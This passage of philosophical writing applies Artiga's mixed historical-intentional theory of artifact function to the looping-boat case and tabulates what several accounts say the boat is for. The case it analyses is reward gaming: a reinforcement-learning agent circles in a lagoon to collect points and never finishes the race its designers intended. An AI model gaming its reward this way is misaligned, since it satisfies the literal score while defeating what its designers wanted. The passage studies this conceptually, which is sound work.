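Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* combines the historical and intention-based accounts. An effect is a clear case of an artefact's function if people have reproduced things of that type partly because they had this effect, and someone with control over the object designs, makes or intends to use it for this effect. An effect that meets only one of these conditions can still be a function, but only as a marginal case.

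A hammer meets both the intentional and the historical condition. An amulet against the evil eye meets only the intentional one, because no amulet has ever worked. A totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity without anyone intending it to. If people keep making totem poles partly because of this effect, the pole meets only the historical condition. A rock that happens to block the wind meets neither.

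The control requirement prevents functions from being too easy to create. Someone who decides at home that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest doesn't give it a new function. But Artiga doesn't require the object to be able to do its job, so the first zip could have been for fastening clothes even if it didn't work.

Applying this theory to the boat means treating the reinforcement of its behaviour like the reproduction of hammers. This stretches the theory, because Artiga has in mind people copying objects, not a program adjusting weights. If we accept this, finishing the race resembles the amulet's protection, since the designers intended it but training never reinforced it. Collecting points met both conditions at first. Once the designers saw the boat circling and no longer wanted a high score, collecting points met only the historical condition, like the totem pole's effect on the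 group.

The table compares what each account implies about the looping boat, assuming that the designers wanted it to finish the race and that nobody used it for anything else.

| Account | What the boat is for | Is the looping boat failing? |
|---|---|---|
| Historical function, as Williams applies it to AI | Collecting points | No |
| Goals from reinforcement learning (Butlin) | Collecting more reward, which is also the boat's own goal | No |
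| Deployment function | Finishing the race | Yes |
| Derived agency, if the purpose follows the specification | Getting a high score | No |
| Derived agency, if the purpose follows the intention | Finishing the race | Yes |
| Mixed theory (Artiga) | Collecting points, and marginally finishing | Only at finishing |

Artiga's distinction between clear and marginal functions helps explain why both answers are tempting. He observes that we can infer almost nothing about an amulet's structure from its function, but a lot about an umbrella's from knowing that it keeps off rain. Similarly, someone who knew only that the boat was for finishing races would never predict that it would circle in a lagoon, while someone who knew only that it was for collecting points could predict the circling but not that its designers would be unhappy with it.

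The accounts also differ on what happens if the designers replace the score with a reward for finishing and continue training. The boat gradually acquires a new function on the historical account, whereas on the intention-based account it gets better at the function it already had.
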